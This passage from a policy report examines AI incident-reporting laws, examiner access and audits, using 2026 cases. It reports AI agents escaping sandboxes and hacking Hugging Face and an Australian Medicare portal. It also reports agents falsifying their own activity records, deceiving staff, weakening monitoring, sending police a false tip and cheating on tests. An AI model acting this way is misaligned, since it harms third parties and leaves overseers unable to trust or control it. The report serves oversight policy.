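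The Act distinguishes a model, essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, a product that uses a model. Its drafters wrote the definition of a serious incident for systems, before they added the chapter on general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that steals data without damaging equipment may not count, because "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects.

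The European Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines stating that serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The Code of Practice has a similar rule with a five-day deadline. Neither document binds a court, but the Institute finds the Commission's reading persuasive. The reporting duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers that only the company can see, and it would be odd to exclude the kind of incident most likely to reveal one.

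Near misses are harder to cover with reporting rules. If Tarn's agent had reached the hospital's server and failed to get past the login page, there would have been no breach and no harm. The event would still show that Tarn's agents can get out of its test environment and that they attack third parties. The Institute thinks developers should report a near miss when it indicates a material increase in systemic risk, and it asks the AI Office to say so in new guidelines. Until then, a company has a reasonable legal argument for not reporting one.

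The Act's gap for models that a company never sells may also mean that an incident involving only an internal model does not have to be reported at all. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that argument does not cover a model the company never intends to sell.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under the three regimes

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model, but says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

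Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Together with Hugging Face's later analysis, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, they give this sequence:

- **4 July:** Agents in training overloaded an internal OpenAI system, to which they had gained unauthorised access, and caused an outage. OpenAI cut off the access and repaired the flaw.
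- **9 to 13 July:** Agents hacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. It had also told law enforcement.
- **19 July:** OpenAI identified the attack on its own systems and began to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realised that its own agents had carried out the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced this publicly.

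Three of the four categories in SB 53 do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is deception, which Arnold and Llerena split into conditions that must all hold: the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, it did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

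When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The Institute for Law & AI has since noted that some agents falsified the records of their own activity, which makes deception much easier to argue. The second condition probably holds too. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

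Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, since a breach with limited financial damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. One could reasonably reply that SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and that this was an actual attack of that kind on a company's production servers. A lawyer for OpenAI could defend either reading, and OpenAI itself initially decides which to adopt.

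The internal model may also fall outside SB 53. The law covers incidents that involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not establish whether the internal model's training exceeded that threshold.

If the breach qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its identical definition leaves the same doubts about whether the breach qualified. If it did, the Act would have required a report by 23 July, or by 22 July if the facts known on 19 July already supported a reasonable belief. Under the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, the company had to report a serious cybersecurity breach by 25 July. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but the Institute does not say when.

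The public announcement on 21 July came before all of these deadlines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the attack on 11 July. For nearly all of that time, according to Willison's dates, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, so a stricter deadline would hardly have helped Hugging Face.

An earlier report might have done more. On 4 July OpenAI already knew that agents had broken into an internal system and brought it down. A rule that covered such events and gave companies 72 hours to report them would have put a report before an authority by 7 July, two days before the hacking of Hugging Face began. A 15-day rule would have allowed the report to arrive as late as 19 July, when the attack was over. An agency probably would not have intervened within two days. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had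 done and what would stop them from doing it again, and the company's actual answer to the second question was inadequate.

### The Australian Medicare portal and the start of the clock

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The government therefore received notice at least 72 days after the access, and perhaps as many as 101. OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of those days. The notice was late by every standard in the table if the clock starts at the event. If it starts at discovery, the notice would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August, but it would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline whenever in August the company found out.

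These calculations are hypothetical. The access is not publicly known to have injured anyone, so SB 53 probably did not require a report, and any report would have gone to California authorities rather than Australian ones. The Institute for Law & AI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office.

The case shows a weakness in every reporting deadline that starts at discovery. OpenAI took at least a month to notice the incident, and no deadline was running during that time. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents, and discovers them later, so it reports less than a careful competitor. The Institute would add a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company cannot benefit from failing to look for them. A simpler addition would be to require developers to report when the incident happened, when they first had signs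 of it and when they were sure. Officials could then see long gaps and ask about them.

### How much reporting was voluntary

The Hugging Face breach was followed by many other disclosures, and few of them clearly had to be made under any AI law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list several from a single month:

- On 2 October OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government website.
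- On 9 October Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for public data on a state website. The data turned out to be Georgia's voter records.
- On 20 October OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring.

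The last of these comes closest to a reportable incident in California. The agents deceived their developer and interfered with monitoring during ordinary work, not a test. The remaining condition is a material increase in catastrophic risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. If it judged the increase immaterial, it did not have to report the incident to the state.

Voluntary disclosure can be more detailed than the law requires. SB 53 would have required only a "short and plain statement" about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's technical report ran to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and two research groups published a longer analysis at the company's request.

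But outsiders cannot tell whether companies that disclose no incidents have had any. In July KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not prove that nothing had happened there. Within weeks Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Even a company that discloses a lot may not disclose everything to everyone. OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

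Arnold and Llerena expect cooperative companies to face more scrutiny than secretive ones. In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas about security incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had disclosed the most.

The number of reports California has received is unknown. Developers and the public can file confidential reports through the state's portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the portal gives no count. No filed report has become public, though the office may have received some. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about Hugging Face, but did not name the authorities. The first official information should come in the office's annual report, which SB 53 requires from 1 January 2027. Because the law covers so few developers,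 the report's "anonymized and aggregated" information may be only a single small number.

The federal government has responded with advice that developers are not legally required to follow. On 16 October the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten practices for handling incidents while developers train or test advanced agents. They include limiting the tools and networks that agents can use and keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Both address failures from 2026, when agents reached networks they should not have and interfered with the systems monitoring them.

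California may go further, but the legislature would have to change the law first. In a September order, Newsom asked for a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to a CalMatters story republished by KPBS. The November recommendations would expand reporting and require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down a model, Random Lengths News reported.

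### Evidence from aviation

The best-known system for reporting near misses began after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

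The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA. Analysts read the report, call the pilot if something is unclear, and remove the name and other identifying details. They send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and the industry, and put many of the anonymised reports in a public database. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed the report within 10 days and has no recent record of violations. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

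The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years roughly 100,000 a year. These figures show that people will report near misses in large numbers when it is safe to do so, but not how many lives the reports have saved. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better engines, navigation and training also contributed, and there was no comparable industry without the reports to measure against.

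### Evidence from data-breach laws

Data breach laws allow a better natural comparison because American states adopted them at different times, starting with California in 2003. These laws require a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft across states before and after adoption, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

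The effect is modest, about 61 fewer thefts in every 1,000. It also took time to show up, since an earlier version of the study with fewer years of data found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are an imperfect measure too, because people who receive a warning letter may be more likely to notice a theft and complain, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

Telling customers about a data breach could have this effect in two ways. A customer who learns that a shop has lost her card number can cancel the card before anyone uses it. A shop that expects to send embarrassing letters to a million customers also has a reason to protect their data better.

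### What AI reporting lacks

Neither mechanism from the data-breach laws works well under the AI laws, because reports go to governments in confidence. The people at risk do not learn that they need to protect themselves, and Hugging Face had to find the intruders itself. Companies also face little embarrassment, since the public cannot read the reports.

The aviation system also shares each lesson with people who might make the same mistake. California's office may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no authority to share them with other developers. A flaw that let agents escape at one company could therefore remain unfixed at another, much as United's warning stayed within United. The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting the office send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness and publish anonymised findings quickly when necessary.

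Pilots can also report without fear of penalties, within limits. Under the European Commission's template for model providers, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That protection is weaker than a waiver of penalties, and the AI Office both collects the reports and enforces the rules. The Institute suggests a safe harbour like aviation's, or at least a promise to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith.

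Giving immunity to those who report incidents is riskier with AI companies than with pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake was on the aeroplane, and so has a strong reason to want the hazard fixed. A company with immunity might test recklessly and file a report each time something escaped. Aviation excludes accidents and deliberate acts from immunity, which would be a sensible minimum for AI. Anonymity would also protect AI companies much less, since there are only a handful of developers and a description of an unusual model may identify which one reported.

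A reporting rule is of little use if its definition of an incident excludes most of the events worth learning from. The Institute's first recommendation to California is to list observable events that developers must report whether or not anybody is harmed: theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or damage to critical infrastructure. It would also extend the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold, and add near misses that the developer considers important.

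This would have covered both the 4 July outage and the Hugging Face breach without any argument about catastrophic risk. It could also produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the evaluator METR that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every successful trick in a test counts as circumventing a control, a large developer might have to file reports constantly, and officials would struggle to find the serious ones.

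Arnold and Llerena's proposal deals with much of that problem by having companies report the most severe incidents at once and send the rest in periodic batches, combined and anonymised where possible. A company would report a model's escape onto the open internet to the state within days, but would list a thousand attempts to cheat on a coding test as a single total in its next quarterly report.

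## What outside examiners are allowed to see

A company writes its own incident reports, so they contain only what its staff noticed and understood. An outside examiner may find what the staff missed. How much she can find depends on her depth of access, meaning how much of the model, its records and the company she is allowed to see.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues set out the terms that most later work uses. An examiner with black-box access sends the model questions and reads the answers. An examiner with white-box access can also inspect and change the numbers inside the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests alone cannot support a rigorous audit,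 partly because an examiner who finds no failure cannot tell whether she failed to ask the right question.

An examiner who has only the public interface to Tarn 4 can test whether a customer could get past the pathogen filter, and may find that it fails more often than Tarn reported. But she cannot measure how much the model could reveal about pathogens without the filter, because the filter blocks the rest of her requests.

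If Tarn gives an outside examiner a version of the model without the filter or the refusal training, she can test what would happen if those safeguards failed. That version might help in 60 of 100 attempts. Tarn's own test, run with the refusal training but before it added the filter, found that the model helped in only 4, which would mean that refusals had hidden most of what the model could do.

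Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. An examiner who can fine-tune Tarn 4 can test what someone who stole the weights could train the model to do. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC Evals said it would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

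Access to the model's internals and reasoning records lets an examiner investigate why it behaved as it did. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If Tarn 4 refuses a request after writing in its chain of thought that the request looks like a safety test, the refusal is poor evidence of how it would treat a real poisoner. The chain of thought can be incomplete, so she may also want to check the model's internal activity for signs that it suspected a test.

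Finally, with training records, internal documents and interviews, she can investigate how a behaviour arose and what the company knew about it. She would learn that Tarn's second pathogen test was easier than its first and that the head of testing objected, which no experiment on the model could reveal. For METR's review of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, Anthropic provided unredacted internal materials, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

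*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

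*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum but lists some advantages it has over deeper access: the results show how the system behaves in practice, the same test works on any model, and the company exposes fewer secrets. A black-box test may well be the best evidence of whether customers can misuse a product. It is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent, and it cannot examine the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems in early 2026, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

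### Two ways to grade an examination

A company can call almost any outside test independent, whether the tester had a week with the public product or a year inside the company. Two proposals from January 2026 are meant to make such differences in access clear.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and define three levels. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, and the highest is white-box access with comprehensive information. If the AI Office adopted such a scale, Tarn could not satisfy the Code by giving an examiner an ordinary customer account.

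*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it had 47 co-authors and is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor still has to take a good deal on trust. The highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The framework recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels need methods that nobody has yet worked out fully.

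### Time, choice of tests and freedom to publish

An examiner with deep access can still produce a weak report if she has too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models. A person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing.

When testing starts also matters. A January 2025 METR essay argued that testing before public release is too late for some risks, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's own staff and agents are using it. The Hugging Face breach later supported this argument.

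A company that chooses the tests can steer the examiner away from a weak spot, even unintentionally. For example, it might ask her to test in English whether the model helps with pathogens, even though its filter works worst in other languages. The examiner also needs to keep her questions from the company, which could otherwise train the model to handle those questions without fixing the wider problem.

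Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which differ in how much they can see and whether they need its approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Those in the top tier also get access similar to an employee's. A reader who sees only favourable reports from the lowest tier can't know whether the company held back others.

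### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The investigation of the July 2026 breach shows how these terms work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' access in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

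OpenAI invited the examiners to its premises for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days. It gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, with the raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. The examiners also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse the material.

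The extra visits changed the findings. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. At that point they believed that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the message board, meant a phase of some project. On the third visit, with the larger set of records, they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work.

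They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An examiner who can read only what the company hands over should want a check like this.

The investigators also could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. The agreement covered seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, and left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the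 report to thirty quotations from the raw chains of thought.

The investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand records, many of them millions of words long. That was too much for people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that some of that work was deliberately misleading.

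Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows the pressure on any examiner who needs the company's goodwill to be given access again.

The levels of access do not always build on one another. The investigators had reasoning records and interviews, which few examiners get, but could not query the main model. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

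### Voluntary agreements with governments

Most government access also depends on the company's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 with the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both also work with the UK AI Security Institute. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK institute began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. It tested them in weekly rounds, with tools that OpenAI does not offer to the public. Unlike nonprofits, government testers can bring classified knowledge of weapons. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and neither institute can compel it to hand over a model.

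President Trump's executive order of June 2026 widened this kind of access without making it compulsory. It asked developers to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It also told security agencies to develop classified tests for those models.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

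An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, before and between releases, instead of testing one finished model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The companies have carried out these pledges very differently.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, even though they already did business together. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.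 METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily routine is similar, but Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank has no legal power to remove its examiners.

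OpenAI announced its first group on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, but each has its own limits:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
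- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

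The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged METR's task is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

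OpenAI's arrangement differs most sharply from Anthropic's in evaluators' contact with staff. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by HeadTopics, reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

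Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that it declined. This rule keeps gossip out of published findings, which is a fair aim. At Tarn, though, it would keep the head of testing's objection from the public unless Tarn confirmed it or the examiner found it in a document. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, her colleagues might hesitate to talk to an examiner at all.

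On the evidence so far, Anthropic has come close to its pledge and OpenAI has made a useful but smaller start. Both programmes are only weeks old, and neither company has had to decide what to do about a seriously damaging report.

### Access that a developer cannot refuse

The European Commission can compel access to general-purpose AI models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026.

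Before requesting access, the Commission may discuss the provider's own tests and safeguards with the provider. It would then send a request that states the reasons, sets a deadline and warns of the fine for refusing, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must give access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the examination.

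The wording of Article 92 could cover every level of access to the model itself, but it does not mention fine-tuning, chains of thought or interviews with staff. A provider might argue that access through an interface is enough, and the Commission would then have to explain why it needs more. Article 92 also does not tie access to any fixed stage of a model's development. The AI Office can use it only in response to a doubt about a model, so it has to learn of a problem first.

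US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a bill to provide access to advanced models for review 45 days before release. A Republican objection blocked the bill in the Senate on 29 September, and Warner vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Forty-five days is slightly longer than Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, so it would allow for serious work. Tarn would have to give reviewers Tarn 4 about six weeks before the planned Monday release, when it might still be changing the filter. The reviewers would then also need access to the final version, as ARC Evals pointed out about GPT-4. A deadline counted back from release also would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

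### Safe harbours for independent researchers

All the examiners described so far had an invitation or legal authority. Academics, journalists and hobbyists with neither also find many flaws, but their work can look exactly like misuse. A researcher testing Tarn 4's filter has to try to get past it, which Tarn's terms of use probably forbid. Tarn's software cannot distinguish her from a poisoner and may close her account during the study.

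Midjourney banned Reid Southen's account while he was researching whether its image generator could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films, then banned a new account he opened to continue. He and Gary Marcus showed that it could in an article for IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Their research concerned copyright, but a company could also ban someone who was testing whether its model would help with weapons.

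The risk of legal action can stop research before it starts. A company might sue a researcher for breaching its terms, or claim that bypassing a safeguard broke anti-hacking laws. Even if the company would never do either, a doctoral student without a lawyer can't safely assume so. Researchers may then avoid the most important tests, or post a flaw anonymously online instead of reporting it to the company.

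A safe harbour is a promise or law that shields a person from such consequences if she stays within stated limits. Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. Under the technical one, it would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Each is of limited use alone, because the company could still penalise researchers in the other way.

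Many companies already had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding a flaw that exposes users' data. These often did not cover testing whether a model can be made to give dangerous answers. OpenAI extended its policy to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the proposal described the extended policy's scope as still unclear.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing their models and publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. But signatories set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so it is unclear whether the commitment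 protects a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account.

American law offers less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that most of the researchers' problems, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from that law. If that is right, no exemption would have kept Southen's account open, because that would have required a promise from the company or a new statute.

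A poisoner might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another independent body could vet researchers before companies protect their accounts. Protecting an account also doesn't require a company to help the researcher. Tarn could leave its filter on and refuse every dangerous request, but still agree not to ban a vetted researcher for making such requests.

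### Keeping secrets during an examination

Developers have good security reasons to limit deep access. An examiner who receives a copy of the weights becomes another target for thieves, and one who tests a model without its safeguards runs its most dangerous version. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of the tests. Some such tests deliberately use weaker safeguards. METR also reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

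The simplest remedy is to keep the model where it is. Examiners can work in the developer's offices and on its machines, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI. An interface can also let them fine-tune a model or study its internals without holding the weights, as Casper and colleagues recommended. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive information to small groups (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

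Working on the developer's machines creates the opposite problem, because the developer may be able to watch the examiner. A cryptographic method called secure computation can help. It lets two parties run a calculation together without showing each other their inputs, so the examiner does not see the weights and the developer does not see the questions. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity test for which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say of another set-up that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests, where the questions may be secret.

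These methods suit tests with fixed questions and a score. They help much less when an examiner has to read training records and talk to staff, because she cannot do that work without learning secrets. Contracts have to govern that work, with confidentiality duties, rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes among its protocols.

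Trade secrets cause the most trouble when examiners publish their findings. In November METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

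That is a better reason for withholding evidence than embarrassment, since publishing methods for faster AI research could make the race between companies worse. But readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR is allowed to describe what it had to leave out, so readers can at least see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. A stronger remedy would be to give a government office the full version in confidence, so that someone besides METR and Anthropic could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The EU's AI Office already receives unredacted safety frameworks.

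## Required audits and who may carry them out

In an audit, the examiner must say whether a company met a stated standard. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach instead covered questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on before it began. California's SB 53 does not require audits. Illinois's SB 315 borrows much of that law and adds an annual audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 7 July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

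### The steps of an audit

Suppose Tarn has its first Illinois audit in 2028. The auditor checks only whether Tarn has met the duties in section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Those duties cover safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements, and are much the same as the ones in California's law.

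Tarn appoints its own auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither Tarn nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Tarn pays the auditor's fee but may not make it depend on the findings.

She then collects evidence. The Act entitles her to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything Tarn has published under the Act. Tarn may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Because this right covers only materials, she has no express right to interview the head of testing. The FRONTIER Act uses most of the same wording but adds "personnel" and "systems", which would give her that right.

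Her report has to state whether Tarn "substantially complied". If Tarn skipped a pathogen test that it promised in its framework, she describes the lapse, explains why it happened and recommends a remedy. She also assesses Tarn's internal controls, such as whether the executive in charge of the framework has enough authority to enforce it. The report lists everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and the methods used. The Act gives Tarn no separate right of reply, although the explanation of each lapse will usually reflect Tarn's account.

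Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarn must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Tarn makes the redactions and has to justify them, but officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version, so they cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

An unfavorable report has no automatic consequence, and the auditor cannot delay a release or order a repair. But Tarn breaks its legal duty to follow its framework if it skips a test, so the attorney general can use the report to look for violations.

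### Keeping a plan and being safe

Tarn can pass this audit with a model that is too dangerous to release. Suppose its framework promises a pathogen test before every release, a safeguard if the model helps in more than 2 of 100 attempts, and a retest afterwards. The model, Tarn 4, helped in 4 of 100 attempts on the first test. Tarn added a filter, and the model helped in 1 of 100 attempts on the retest. The auditor finds the logs of both tests, the date the filter was added and the signed decision to release, and passes Tarn because it did what its framework promised.

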